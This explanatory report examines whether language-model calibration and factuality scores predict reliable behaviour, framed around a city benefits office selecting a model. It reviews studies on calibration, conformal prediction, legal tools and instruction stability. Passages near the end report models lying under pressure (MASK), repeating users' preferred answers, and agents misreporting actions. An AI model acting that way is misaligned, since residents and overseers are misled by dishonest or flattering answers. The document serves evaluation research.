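PaLM 2's citations for appeals cases were almost all wrong, but its ECE was a nearly perfect 0.004. Its sampled answers almost never matched, so its confidence was correctly close to zero, and an office using a confidence threshold would have rejected nearly all of these answers. Llama 2 was wrong with high confidence when the prompt included worked examples. It answered that none of the real cases existed, with an ECE of at least 0.996, so its confidence gave no warning of the errors.

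Between these extremes, the ECE doesn't show whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, agreement separated right from wrong answers better than chance on professional law questions, but far less well than on school mathematics. A fixed threshold would therefore have let many legal errors through.

The models made errors much less often on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, and most often on the oldest and newest ones. They also made errors more often on lower-court cases than on Supreme Court cases. The office's rules are local and change often, so district court results are probably a better guide than Supreme Court results to how well models will handle them.

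The ranking of models can change when a question contains a false premise. Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissenting opinions that the named judge had never written. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false premise 69% of the time and GPT-3.5 34%. When asked what year a case was overruled, although it never had been, GPT-4 accepted the premise 53% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Llama 2 rejected nearly all the false premises, but often by claiming that the case or judge didn't exist. Residents will also ask questions with false premises, such as how to apply for an exemption that the city doesn't offer.

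Even the form of the prompt can reverse a result. GPT-3.5's error rate was 0% when Dahl and colleagues asked it directly for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, and 100% when they included three worked examples in the prompt. Most likely, the model refused to answer the direct question, which the researchers didn't count as an error, and the examples led it to invent quotations.

These models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, though newer models still made many errors on HalluHard's legal questions. Calibration can still be good in a specialist field. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, GPT-4's token probabilities were close to its accuracy on medical licensing questions. However, those questions came with a list of possible answers, which a patient's own question would not.

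### Hard questions and easy ones

Differences in difficulty may explain much of the variation between subjects. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards, and list where they departed from it.

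They report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Weighting their published figures for each set by the number of questions instead gives about 81% and 72%. The confidence and accuracy levels are therefore uncertain, but the gap is nine points either way. The next table averages the eleven models on each set, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
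|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval, judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LifeEval, predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| SciQ, multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |

The models were overconfident on the four datasets with the lowest accuracy and underconfident on the two easiest. (For HaluEval, accuracy means the share of supplied answers that were true.) GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 on SciQ and 0.50 on LSAT-AR, so a supplier could report an error ten times smaller by choosing SciQ.

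How hard a question is depends on the model. Four of the eleven models got 95% to 97% of the LSAT-AR puzzles right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. OpenAI's o3, one of the four, was underconfident, with 82% confidence and 97% accuracy. The average overconfidence of 25 points therefore describes neither group well.

The LSAT-AR results call for some caution because Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which left 86 of the original 230. The excluded questions may well have been harder, and 86 questions give accuracy only to within about ten points. However, GPT-4o's 50-point gap is much too large to be due to chance.

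The models' ranking also depended on the questions. o3 was better calibrated than Claude Sonnet 4 on HaluEval, with an ECE of 0.02 against 0.45, but worse on SciQ, with 0.15 against 0.05.

Claude Sonnet 4's confidence on HaluEval was also of little use for telling true answers from false ones. It averaged 96%, although only 52% of the supplied answers were true. Even if the model had given every true answer 100%, its confidence in the false ones would have averaged 91%.

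### A test with known probabilities

Comparing subjects leaves some doubt about the role of difficulty, because the questions also differ in other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives an American's sex and current age, and the model predicts the age at which that person will die. It also gives the probability that its prediction will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a 25-year-old man, it might predict 78 and give a 35% chance of being within five years.

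The researchers calculate the correct probability from government life tables. For a prediction of age k and a margin of r years, it is

P(within r years) = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a prediction of 78 with a five-year margin, the formula adds the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. The evaluator can then compare the model's confidence on each question with a known probability, instead of waiting to see how many answers turn out right.

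With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did.

Michael and colleagues compared five models sold for reasoning with six ordinary chat models. Their predictions were about equally good, but the reasoning models knew better how good they were:

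| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Some of this advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. A language model that reviewed the replies found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But it found almost none in the replies of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an ECE of 0.040. So reasoning itself probably helps, at least when it's clear from the question how difficult it is, though it didn't prevent Claude Sonnet 4's overconfidence on HaluEval.

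### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions become harder or easier.

A simple formula shows the effect. Let m be a model's accuracy over all questions, a its accuracy on one group of questions, and b the share of any change in accuracy that its confidence reflects. Then

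Confidence = m + b × (a − m)

Overconfidence = confidence − a = (1 − b) × (m − a)

A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still be wrong for both hard and easy groups of questions. Suppose m is 75% and b is 0.4. On a hard group with an accuracy of 35%, the model's confidence is 59%, which is 24 points too high. On an easy group with an accuracy of 95%, its confidence is 83%, which is 12 points too low.

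If b is 0, the model is equally confident in everything, as in the example of general and legal questions. The last row of the LifeEval table is roughly an estimate of 1 − b. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, so that model's confidence hardly responded to difficulty, and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

Regression to the mean doesn't fully explain why the eleven models were overconfident by nine points on average, because in this formula the errors cancel out over all questions. Michael and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence arose partly because the tests contained enough hard questions. They add that a model may lack relevant facts without any sign that they are missing.

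The effect is most extreme on very hard tests. ECE is always at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a model that gets 5% of the questions right with an average confidence of 85% has an ECE of at least 80%. To reach the 4% ECE on the supplier's slide with the same accuracy, it would have to lower its average confidence to 9% or less.

Progress on such a test is also easy to misread. If a later model gets 45% right and its average confidence is still 85%, the minimum ECE falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Its calibration on this test has improved, but only because it answers more questions correctly. There is no evidence that its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and the gap could return on a new test that is as hard for it as this one was for the earlier model.

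### Conformal prediction

One remedy is conformal prediction, which uses a sample of the office's own questions to produce sets of possible answers, each guaranteed to contain a right one with a chosen probability. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a version that needs only text from an API.

Suppose the office collects 99 questions and asks the model each one ten times. Software groups matching answers and ranks the groups by size. A caseworker finds the rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it was the most common answer, 2 if it was the second most common, and so on. For a 95% guarantee, the office sorts the 99 ranks from lowest to highest and takes the 95th, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that rank is 2, the software will offer the two most common answers to each new question.

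The method works because, if the new question and the 99 old ones come in random order, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all are sorted by rank. The chance that its rank is no higher than the 95th-lowest rank among the old ones is therefore at least 95%. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident, although a weak model requires larger sets of answers.

A resident can't do much with two different income limits, though a caseworker could check both. For cases where only one answer is useful, Mouzouni calculates a reliability level:

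Reliability level = (questions whose most common answer was right) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of questions checked, and Mouzouni suggests 50 to 100. If the most common answer is right for 96 of 100 questions, the level is 96/101, or 95.0%. In his tests on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8%. GPT-4.1-nano reached only 66.5% on MMLU, so a level measured on one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

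A level based on 100 questions is an estimate. A model whose most common answer is right 92% of the time would get at least 96 of 100 right in about 9% of samples. In those cases, the office would wrongly conclude that the model had met the 95% standard.

The guarantee also requires the new questions to follow the same pattern as the old ones. Statisticians call the method distribution-free, which means that this pattern can be anything. If the office checks its sample in spring and the city introduces a new benefit in summer, the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if staff made up the sample questions and residents ask different ones.

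The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of question separately. An overall level of 95% could mean 99% on two-thirds of the questions and 87% on the rest. The office could run the procedure for each kind, but it would need a new sample each time.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration deals with this problem directly. It requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several groups, which may overlap:

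P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p, for every group g

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a way to do this without changing the language model. Software finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, measured as its share of all answers times the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It replaces the confidence for those answers with their observed accuracy, then repeats the search until the remaining errors are small.

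In the example of general and legal questions, the legal answers are corrected first because ⅓ × 0.20² = 0.013 is larger than ⅔ × 0.10² = 0.007. Their confidence drops from 80% to 60%, and then the confidence of the general answers rises to 90%. The ECE stays at 0, but the Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.14. The office can now send the general answers through at a 90% threshold and hold back the legal ones, which it couldn't do when both had the same confidence.

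Errors can also cancel within a single topic. Fedorova and colleagues corrected the confidence scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by topic. Its computer security answers with corrected confidence between 70% and 80% seemed well calibrated, averaging 76.1% confidence and 74.7% accuracy. But when the model's reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the others. The published percentages imply groups of only 34 and 53 answers, so this example is weak evidence on its own. Across four sets of questions, grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone.

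Most API customers couldn't copy this part of the method because they can't read the model's raw reasoning. The provider could copy it. The office could still form groups from what it can see, such as the topic, the type of household or the language of the question.

Confidence scores need to be checked for discrimination as well as calibration in each group, such as each language. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested a confidence score on translations of the same true and false statements in eight languages. The score was better calibrated in Hindi than in English, with an ECE of 0.06 compared with 0.16, but it was worse at separating true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.78. Its Brier score in Hindi was 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving every statement a 50% chance of being true. The score requires the probabilities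 that a model assigns to a supplied text, which many APIs don't provide, but other kinds of confidence score could also have a low ECE in one language while barely separating true statements from false ones.

Multicalibration requires many marked answers. With five topics, three confidence levels and 100 answers for each combination, caseworkers would have to mark 1,500 replies, and more if some combinations are rare. The definition used by Fedorova and colleagues also allows larger errors in smaller groups. For a group with 1% of the answers, it allows a hundred times the squared error that it allows over all answers. It may therefore give the least protection to the groups that most need it, such as residents with unusual circumstances.

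The method also works only for groups that someone has defined, and the marked answers have to come from the same kind of questions as the new ones. Fedorova and colleagues warn that corrections based on trivia may not suit questions about politics. When they tried their corrections on other sets of questions, the corrections based on reasoning carried over well, though each correction worked best on its own set.

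### What the office's own questions can settle

Testing the model on a random sample of residents' actual questions avoids much of the uncertainty about how closely somebody else's test resembles the office's work. Caseworkers can mark the replies without seeing the model's confidence, then compare accuracy with confidence for each kind of question.

The office mainly needs to know whether any group's error rate exceeds the 5% limit among the replies that no caseworker reads. If caseworkers check 59 such replies in a group and find no errors, the office can rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. If they find one error, they need to have checked 93 replies to reach the same conclusion.

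Groups that ask few of the questions need their own samples. Suppose students ask 2% of the questions, and 60% of the replies to those questions pass the confidence threshold. The office would need a random sample of about 4,900 questions to get 59 of these replies. If it sampled only students' questions, it would need about 100.

Once the office has an error rate for each group, it can calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the replies that residents receive. Suppose replies about documents make up 60% of the total and have an error rate of 1%, those about income make up 38% and have a rate of 6%, and those to students make up 2% and have a rate of 12%. The overall rate is 0.6% + 2.3% + 0.2%, or about 3.1%. If students' share rises to 20% in September, with 45% for documents and 35% for income, the overall rate rises to about 5.0%, right at the managers'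 limit, although the model hasn't changed.

The office can make this calculation without marking any new replies, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same. If the city changes its rules on student income, caseworkers will have to check a new sample of replies to students before the office can use the 12% again.

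## Whether models with better scores behave more reliably

By marking replies to its own questions, the office can learn how one model performs. But it first has to choose which models to try, and for that it will probably rely on published scores. The fourth premise is that models with better scores also fail less in other ways. Testing it takes results from many models and a definition of reliable behavior that doesn't just repeat the score. For the office, reliable behavior has four parts:

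- Few wrong answers reach residents.
- Errors occur mainly on questions that look hard, where people know to check.
- The answer doesn't change when a resident words the question differently.
- The model is honest, which means that it doesn't contradict what it would otherwise give as its answer or misreport what it has done.

A factuality score is most directly relevant to the first. A model could improve on that one and stay the same or get worse on the other three.

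### How much a score adds to general ability

More capable models do better on most tests, so a better factuality score may show only that a model is more capable, which the buyer could have learned from any leaderboard. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely scores on common safety tests track general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety.

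They began by giving each model a general capability score. They took its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the standard deviation 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then found the weighted sum of the twelve results that varied most between models:

Capability scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ × zᵢⱼ

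Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test. The squares of the weights sum to 1. If all twelve weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score √12, or about 3.5. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. Among the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for 71% of the variation in the test results.

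Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each safety measure and the models' capability, after reversing some measures so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that the most capable models are the safest on that measure, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the most capable are the least safe.

| Measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Capability score | 0.81 |
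| Brier score | Accuracy on MMLU | 0.96 |
| RMS calibration error | Accuracy on MMLU | 0.20 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Capability score | −0.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues give the average correlation between pairs of capability tests, 0.675. A fairer comparison is the typical correlation between a capability test and the combined score, roughly √0.71, or 0.84. TruthfulQA's correlation with the combined score is 0.81, so it follows that score almost as closely as the twelve capability tests do.

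The Brier score follows accuracy so closely because it rewards correct answers as well as calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence scores 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence scores 0.24, which is worse, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing ways of getting confidence from the same model, but call it highly misleading for comparing different models.

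RMS calibration error leaves out the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy, so its correlation is much lower, at 0.20. With only 26 models, however, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55.

### What a high correlation does and doesn't imply

A high correlation doesn't make a score wrong. Models that do well on TruthfulQA really do repeat fewer misconceptions. The correlation matters when the buyer already knows how capable a model is and wants to know what else the score reveals. The partial correlation answers that question. Let T be the score, C capability and F freedom from failures in use:

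r(T, F given C) = (r_TF − r_TC × r_FC) / √((1 − r_TC²) × (1 − r_FC²))

In an invented example, freedom from failures correlates at 0.50 with capability and at 0.45 with a calibration or factuality score. If the score correlates with capability at 0.81, as TruthfulQA did, its partial correlation with freedom from failures, controlling for capability, is only 0.09. If the score correlates with capability at 0.20, as RMS calibration error did, the partial correlation is 0.41. The two scores predict failures equally well on their own, but only the second adds much to what a buyer could predict from capability.

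A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a calibration score predicts reliable behavior. Random numbers would also have a correlation near 0, and they predict nothing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. They established that calibration error measures something other than ability, but not whether models with less of it behave more reliably.

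The correlations also come from models that differ greatly in ability. Three leading API models that an office might choose among are much closer in ability, and correlations usually shrink when the range is narrower. Among those models, a factuality score could be more informative than 0.81 suggests, or the differences in scores could be mostly noise.

A correlation across models also doesn't show what happens when a developer changes one of them. TruthfulQA and capability tests rank different models in much the same order, but when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, scores fell on TruthfulQA and mostly did not fall on capability tests.

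A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would report the spread of scores separately from their correlation with ability, because a score could correlate perfectly with ability but rise only from 80.0 to 80.5, which no company would advertise as a breakthrough. The spread shows a buyer whether choosing the higher-scoring model could make a noticeable difference.

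### Wrong answers from legal research tools

The office will be buying a finished service, which may look up documents before it answers. Legal research tools are a well-studied example. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI, sold by LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each retrieves legal documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero.

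The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. They marked the replies by hand, counting a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for the main points. The last column below is calculated from the others.

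| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinate on 17% of all questions. But a lawyer who gets a complete reply from Ask Practical Law AI is more than twice as likely to have been misled as one who gets a complete reply from Lexis+ AI.

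All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4 was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped, but much less than the advertising implied.

LexisNexis's claim may hold in a narrow sense, since its links lead to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real case decided by a different judge. The Westlaw tool stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice them.

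The Westlaw tool's high rate may be partly due to its longer replies, since a single false statement was enough to fail a reply. Its replies averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

In the journal version, published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues point out that tests of retrieval systems often assume that every document in the collection is true and applicable. That assumption is wrong for legal collections, which contain overruled cases and rules from other jurisdictions. It would also be wrong for the office's own files if they still included last year's income limits.

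### The dispute over the legal test

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes a critic who told the researchers to test the company's actual legal research tool instead. The company agreed. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the manager of Ask Practical Law AI explained that it searches only guides and templates written by in-house lawyers and should decline most questions about case law. She also called for realistic test questions.

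The researchers reply that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters says it gave them access in the days before publication, but the researchers say they got it after the first results were out.

The objection about the wrong product was reasonable, but the results for the right one didn't clearly favor the company either. The Westlaw tool gave accurate replies about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Thomson Reuters then cited its own tests and put the tool's accuracy at about 90%, based on how customers use it.

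Counting every incomplete reply as accurate would raise the Westlaw tool's score from 42% to only 67%, so the rest of the gap to 90% has to come from easier questions or more lenient marking. Customers may well ask easier questions. But the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise and less accurate on the kinds of question lawyers actually ask, so trick questions didn't lower the study's figures. Outsiders can check the researchers' questions and marking scheme more easily than they can check a figure from internal testing.

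LexisNexis, by contrast, advertised the study, telling customers in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. That was true of Ask Practical Law AI, but Lexis+ AI was accurate only about one and a half times as often as the Westlaw tool.

### Errors on easy questions

Caseworkers can't read every reply, so they might concentrate on questions that look hard. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The older model gets 95 easy and 20 hard questions right, for an accuracy of 57.5%. The newer one gets 95 easy and 60 hard questions right, for 77.5%. But if caseworkers read only the replies to hard questions, either model will send residents five wrong answers to easy ones.

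*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found a similar pattern in real models. The researchers compared successive models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and the research community's open model, BLOOM. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information in a text, then sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where the model didn't really answer.

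Models were less accurate on tasks that people find difficult, but they also failed on simple ones. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, describes this as the lack of a "safe zone" where people can trust a model completely. The newest models had improved mainly on hard tasks. They were also much more likely than earlier ones to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question, and they didn't avoid hard questions more often than easy ones.

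People checking the answers could tell which tasks were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them, even when they could say they weren't sure. The office is relying on caseworkers to catch errors in the replies they read, so it should measure how often they do.

One objection is that successive models in a family differ in size, training data and post-training all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the errors. Another is that BLOOM and the early LLaMA models are very different from anything a supplier would now sell through an API.

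How avoidance is counted also matters. A model that has had only the first round of training often continues a question with unrelated text. If that counts as avoidance, the category includes behavior very different from admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose such a model responds to 100 questions with 20 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 50 pieces of irrelevant text, while its successor answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Wrong answers have increased from 30 to 40, but the share of attempted answers that are right has risen from 40% to 60%. Whether the successor is less reliable depends on whether its user would have recognized the irrelevant text as useless, and most people would have.

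The researchers didn't repeat the full study on later models. A companion document by Zhou and colleagues instead collects dozens of examples, which they describe as anecdotal, from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples show that the same kinds of failure still occurred in late 2024, but not how often.

Tests with a similar three-way split suggest that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to frequent wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon gave few wrong answers because it declined many of the questions it couldn't answer. Its score doesn't show whether its remaining errors were on questions that look easy.

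### Larger models and long answers

A newer claim that reliability declines with size deserves more caution. It comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint whose abstract begins by stating that bigger language models are less reliable. The preprint bases this on the relative increase in the share of unsupported claims between the start and end of a long answer. A small model that starts with a high error rate has little room to get worse on this measure. The table gives the results for the open Qwen3 models on LongFact-type prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the published starting rates and relative increases.

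| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The largest model made the fewest unsupported claims at both the start and end of its answers. The increase from start to end, in percentage points, was greatest for the 4B model and didn't keep growing with model size. The results are better evidence that the error rate late in long answers can be much higher than an average factuality score suggests, which fits what Min and colleagues found in biographies.

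Chakrabarti also reports that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series. If other researchers confirm this, a service that uses disagreement between samples to find errors would be worst at finding those that come right after another error.

### The same request in different words

Most tests ask each question in one wording, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model would have failed with slightly different wording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models for this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as writing at least 400 words. For each prompt, they made a group of ten related prompts. Some reworded the original, some added a requirement,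 and some changed the original requirement slightly, for example from at least 400 words to around 450.

Reliable@10 is the share of groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 had the best result, about 78%, which is 18.3% lower than its ordinary accuracy of 95.9%. For GPT-3.5, the drop was 54.7%.

Some of the drop is expected because passing all ten prompts in a group is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently with a probability of 0.959, it would have passed all ten in only 66% of groups. It actually did so in 78%, which suggests that its failures cluster in particular groups, so some requests are fairly safe in any wording while others are risky in many wordings.

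Accuracy and stability are related, since GPT-5 was strong on both, but they don't always rank models the same way. Gemma 3 27B placed 17th on ordinary accuracy and 7th on reliable@10. A buyer who shortlisted the ten most accurate models would have excluded it.

IFEval checks the form of a reply, not its truth, so these results may not carry over to facts about benefits. The changed requirements also make some of the ten prompts harder than the original. The office could run a more relevant test by having caseworkers collect ten ways residents ask about each rule and counting how many rules the model gets right in all ten wordings.

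### Accuracy and honesty

Ren and colleagues cite a distinction between truthfulness, where a statement matches the world, and honesty, where it matches what the speaker believes. The distinction affects how the office should respond to an error. If the model learned last year's income limit, giving it the current one will help. But if it gives a caseworker the right limit and tells a hopeful resident what they want to hear, the error needs a different fix, because the model already has the right information.

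The MASK benchmark (2025), developed by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures accuracy and honesty separately. The evaluator first asks a question in several neutral ways. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The evaluator then asks again in a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer differently, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation. The model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and it has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief.

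In an invented version for the office, the model answers neutral questions by saying that payments currently take six weeks, but says two weeks when a system prompt tells it to keep residents calm. The two-week answer is dishonest whichever figure is correct, while the model's accuracy depends on whether its neutral answer of six weeks is right. If payments really take two weeks, the model is both inaccurate and dishonest, yet an ordinary factuality test would mark what it told the resident as correct.

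The MASK Benchmark found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models with good scores on truthfulness tests often lied under pressure. A skeptic could object that a model told to write reassuring text is following instructions, as an actor does, and that calling this a lie goes too far. That objection has some force for obvious role-play, but much less when a resident can't see the system prompt and relies on the answer to plan their rent.

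The correlation of −0.67 from Ren and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Among their 26 chat models, the more capable ones were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to prefer. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had time to work on the problem since, so the office shouldn't assume that more capable models still do this more often. But neither accuracy nor calibration on neutrally worded questions would reveal whether a model does it.

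Honesty about actions also needs a separate test. A model that looks up files and sends letters can report that it sent a letter when it didn't. Factual questions, such as those about birthdays or treaties, can't detect this because they only require the model to answer.

### From single answers to agents

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated on each step but poorly calibrated for a whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and a different example also illustrates it. Suppose two agents each complete runs of ten steps. Both give every step 95% confidence and get 95% of their steps right, so both are perfectly calibrated per step, and a buyer could not tell them apart using scores for single steps. But the first agent's errors are independent, so it completes only about 60% of its runs without an error,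 while the second agent's errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, so it completes 95% without one.

Lin and colleagues measured agents' confidence in the whole run at several points, using four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all points also hid overconfidence late in the runs. Late overconfidence is especially risky for an agent that handles benefits claims, because the last step might be sending the decision.

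That study measured calibration within agent runs. It did not test whether models with better calibration or factuality scores on ordinary questions fail less often as agents or in daily service. To test this, researchers would need three figures for each of many models: the score, a measure of general capability and a failure rate from real use. If better scores had a partial correlation of 0.4 with lower failure rates, after controlling for capability, researchers would need about 48 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, many of them related. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that providers seldom publish calibration scores. Providers and their customers hold most of the data on failure rates in daily use.

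## Whether users see the confidence that was measured

An evaluator calculates a calibration score by reading the model's token probabilities, asking it for its confidence as a percentage, or sending it the same question many times. A resident just types a question, gets one fluent reply, and has to judge from its wording how far to trust it. The fifth premise, that whoever relies on the answer receives the measured confidence, therefore fails unless the wording conveys the same information as the evaluator's figure.

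Measured confidence is the figure the evaluator obtains, while conveyed confidence is the probability of being right that a reader would give the answer after seeing only the text. Suppose the model tells a resident, "The income limit for your household is $1,900 a month." If the office sent the question ten times, six replies would say $1,900 and four $2,100, so the measured confidence is 60%. The sentence expresses no doubt, and a reader might give it a 90% chance of being right. That gap of 30 percentage points would exist even if the 60% were perfectly calibrated.

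### How often models express doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models on 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With an ordinary prompt, few if any replies included a phrase indicating how certain the model was (5% according to the paper's text, 0% according to its table). When prompted to include such a phrase, the models did so in about 65% of replies. Six of the nine models used firm phrases such as "I'm certain" significantly more often than hedges such as "I'm not sure".

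Replies with a firm phrase were right 53% of the time and those with a hedge 32%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the phrases gave some indication of whether a reply was right. The 47% error rate for firm replies comes mostly from prompts that asked for signs of certainty, and it averages GPT-4 with much weaker models such as Llama 2 7B, so it isn't an estimate of how often a current model's ordinary replies are wrong.

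Post-training probably explains part of why models tend not to hedge. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that an open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, firm phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A model trained on such scores would learn to leave out hedges.

### Whether hedges match the spread of answers

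A model that does hedge helps readers only if it hedges the right answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare the wording of each claim with the model's repeated answers:

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σₙ |decisivenessₙ − confidenceₙ|

N is the number of claims in the reply. Decisiveness is how confident the reply sounds about a claim, as estimated by another language model. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. The reply about the income limit would score 1 − |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.7.

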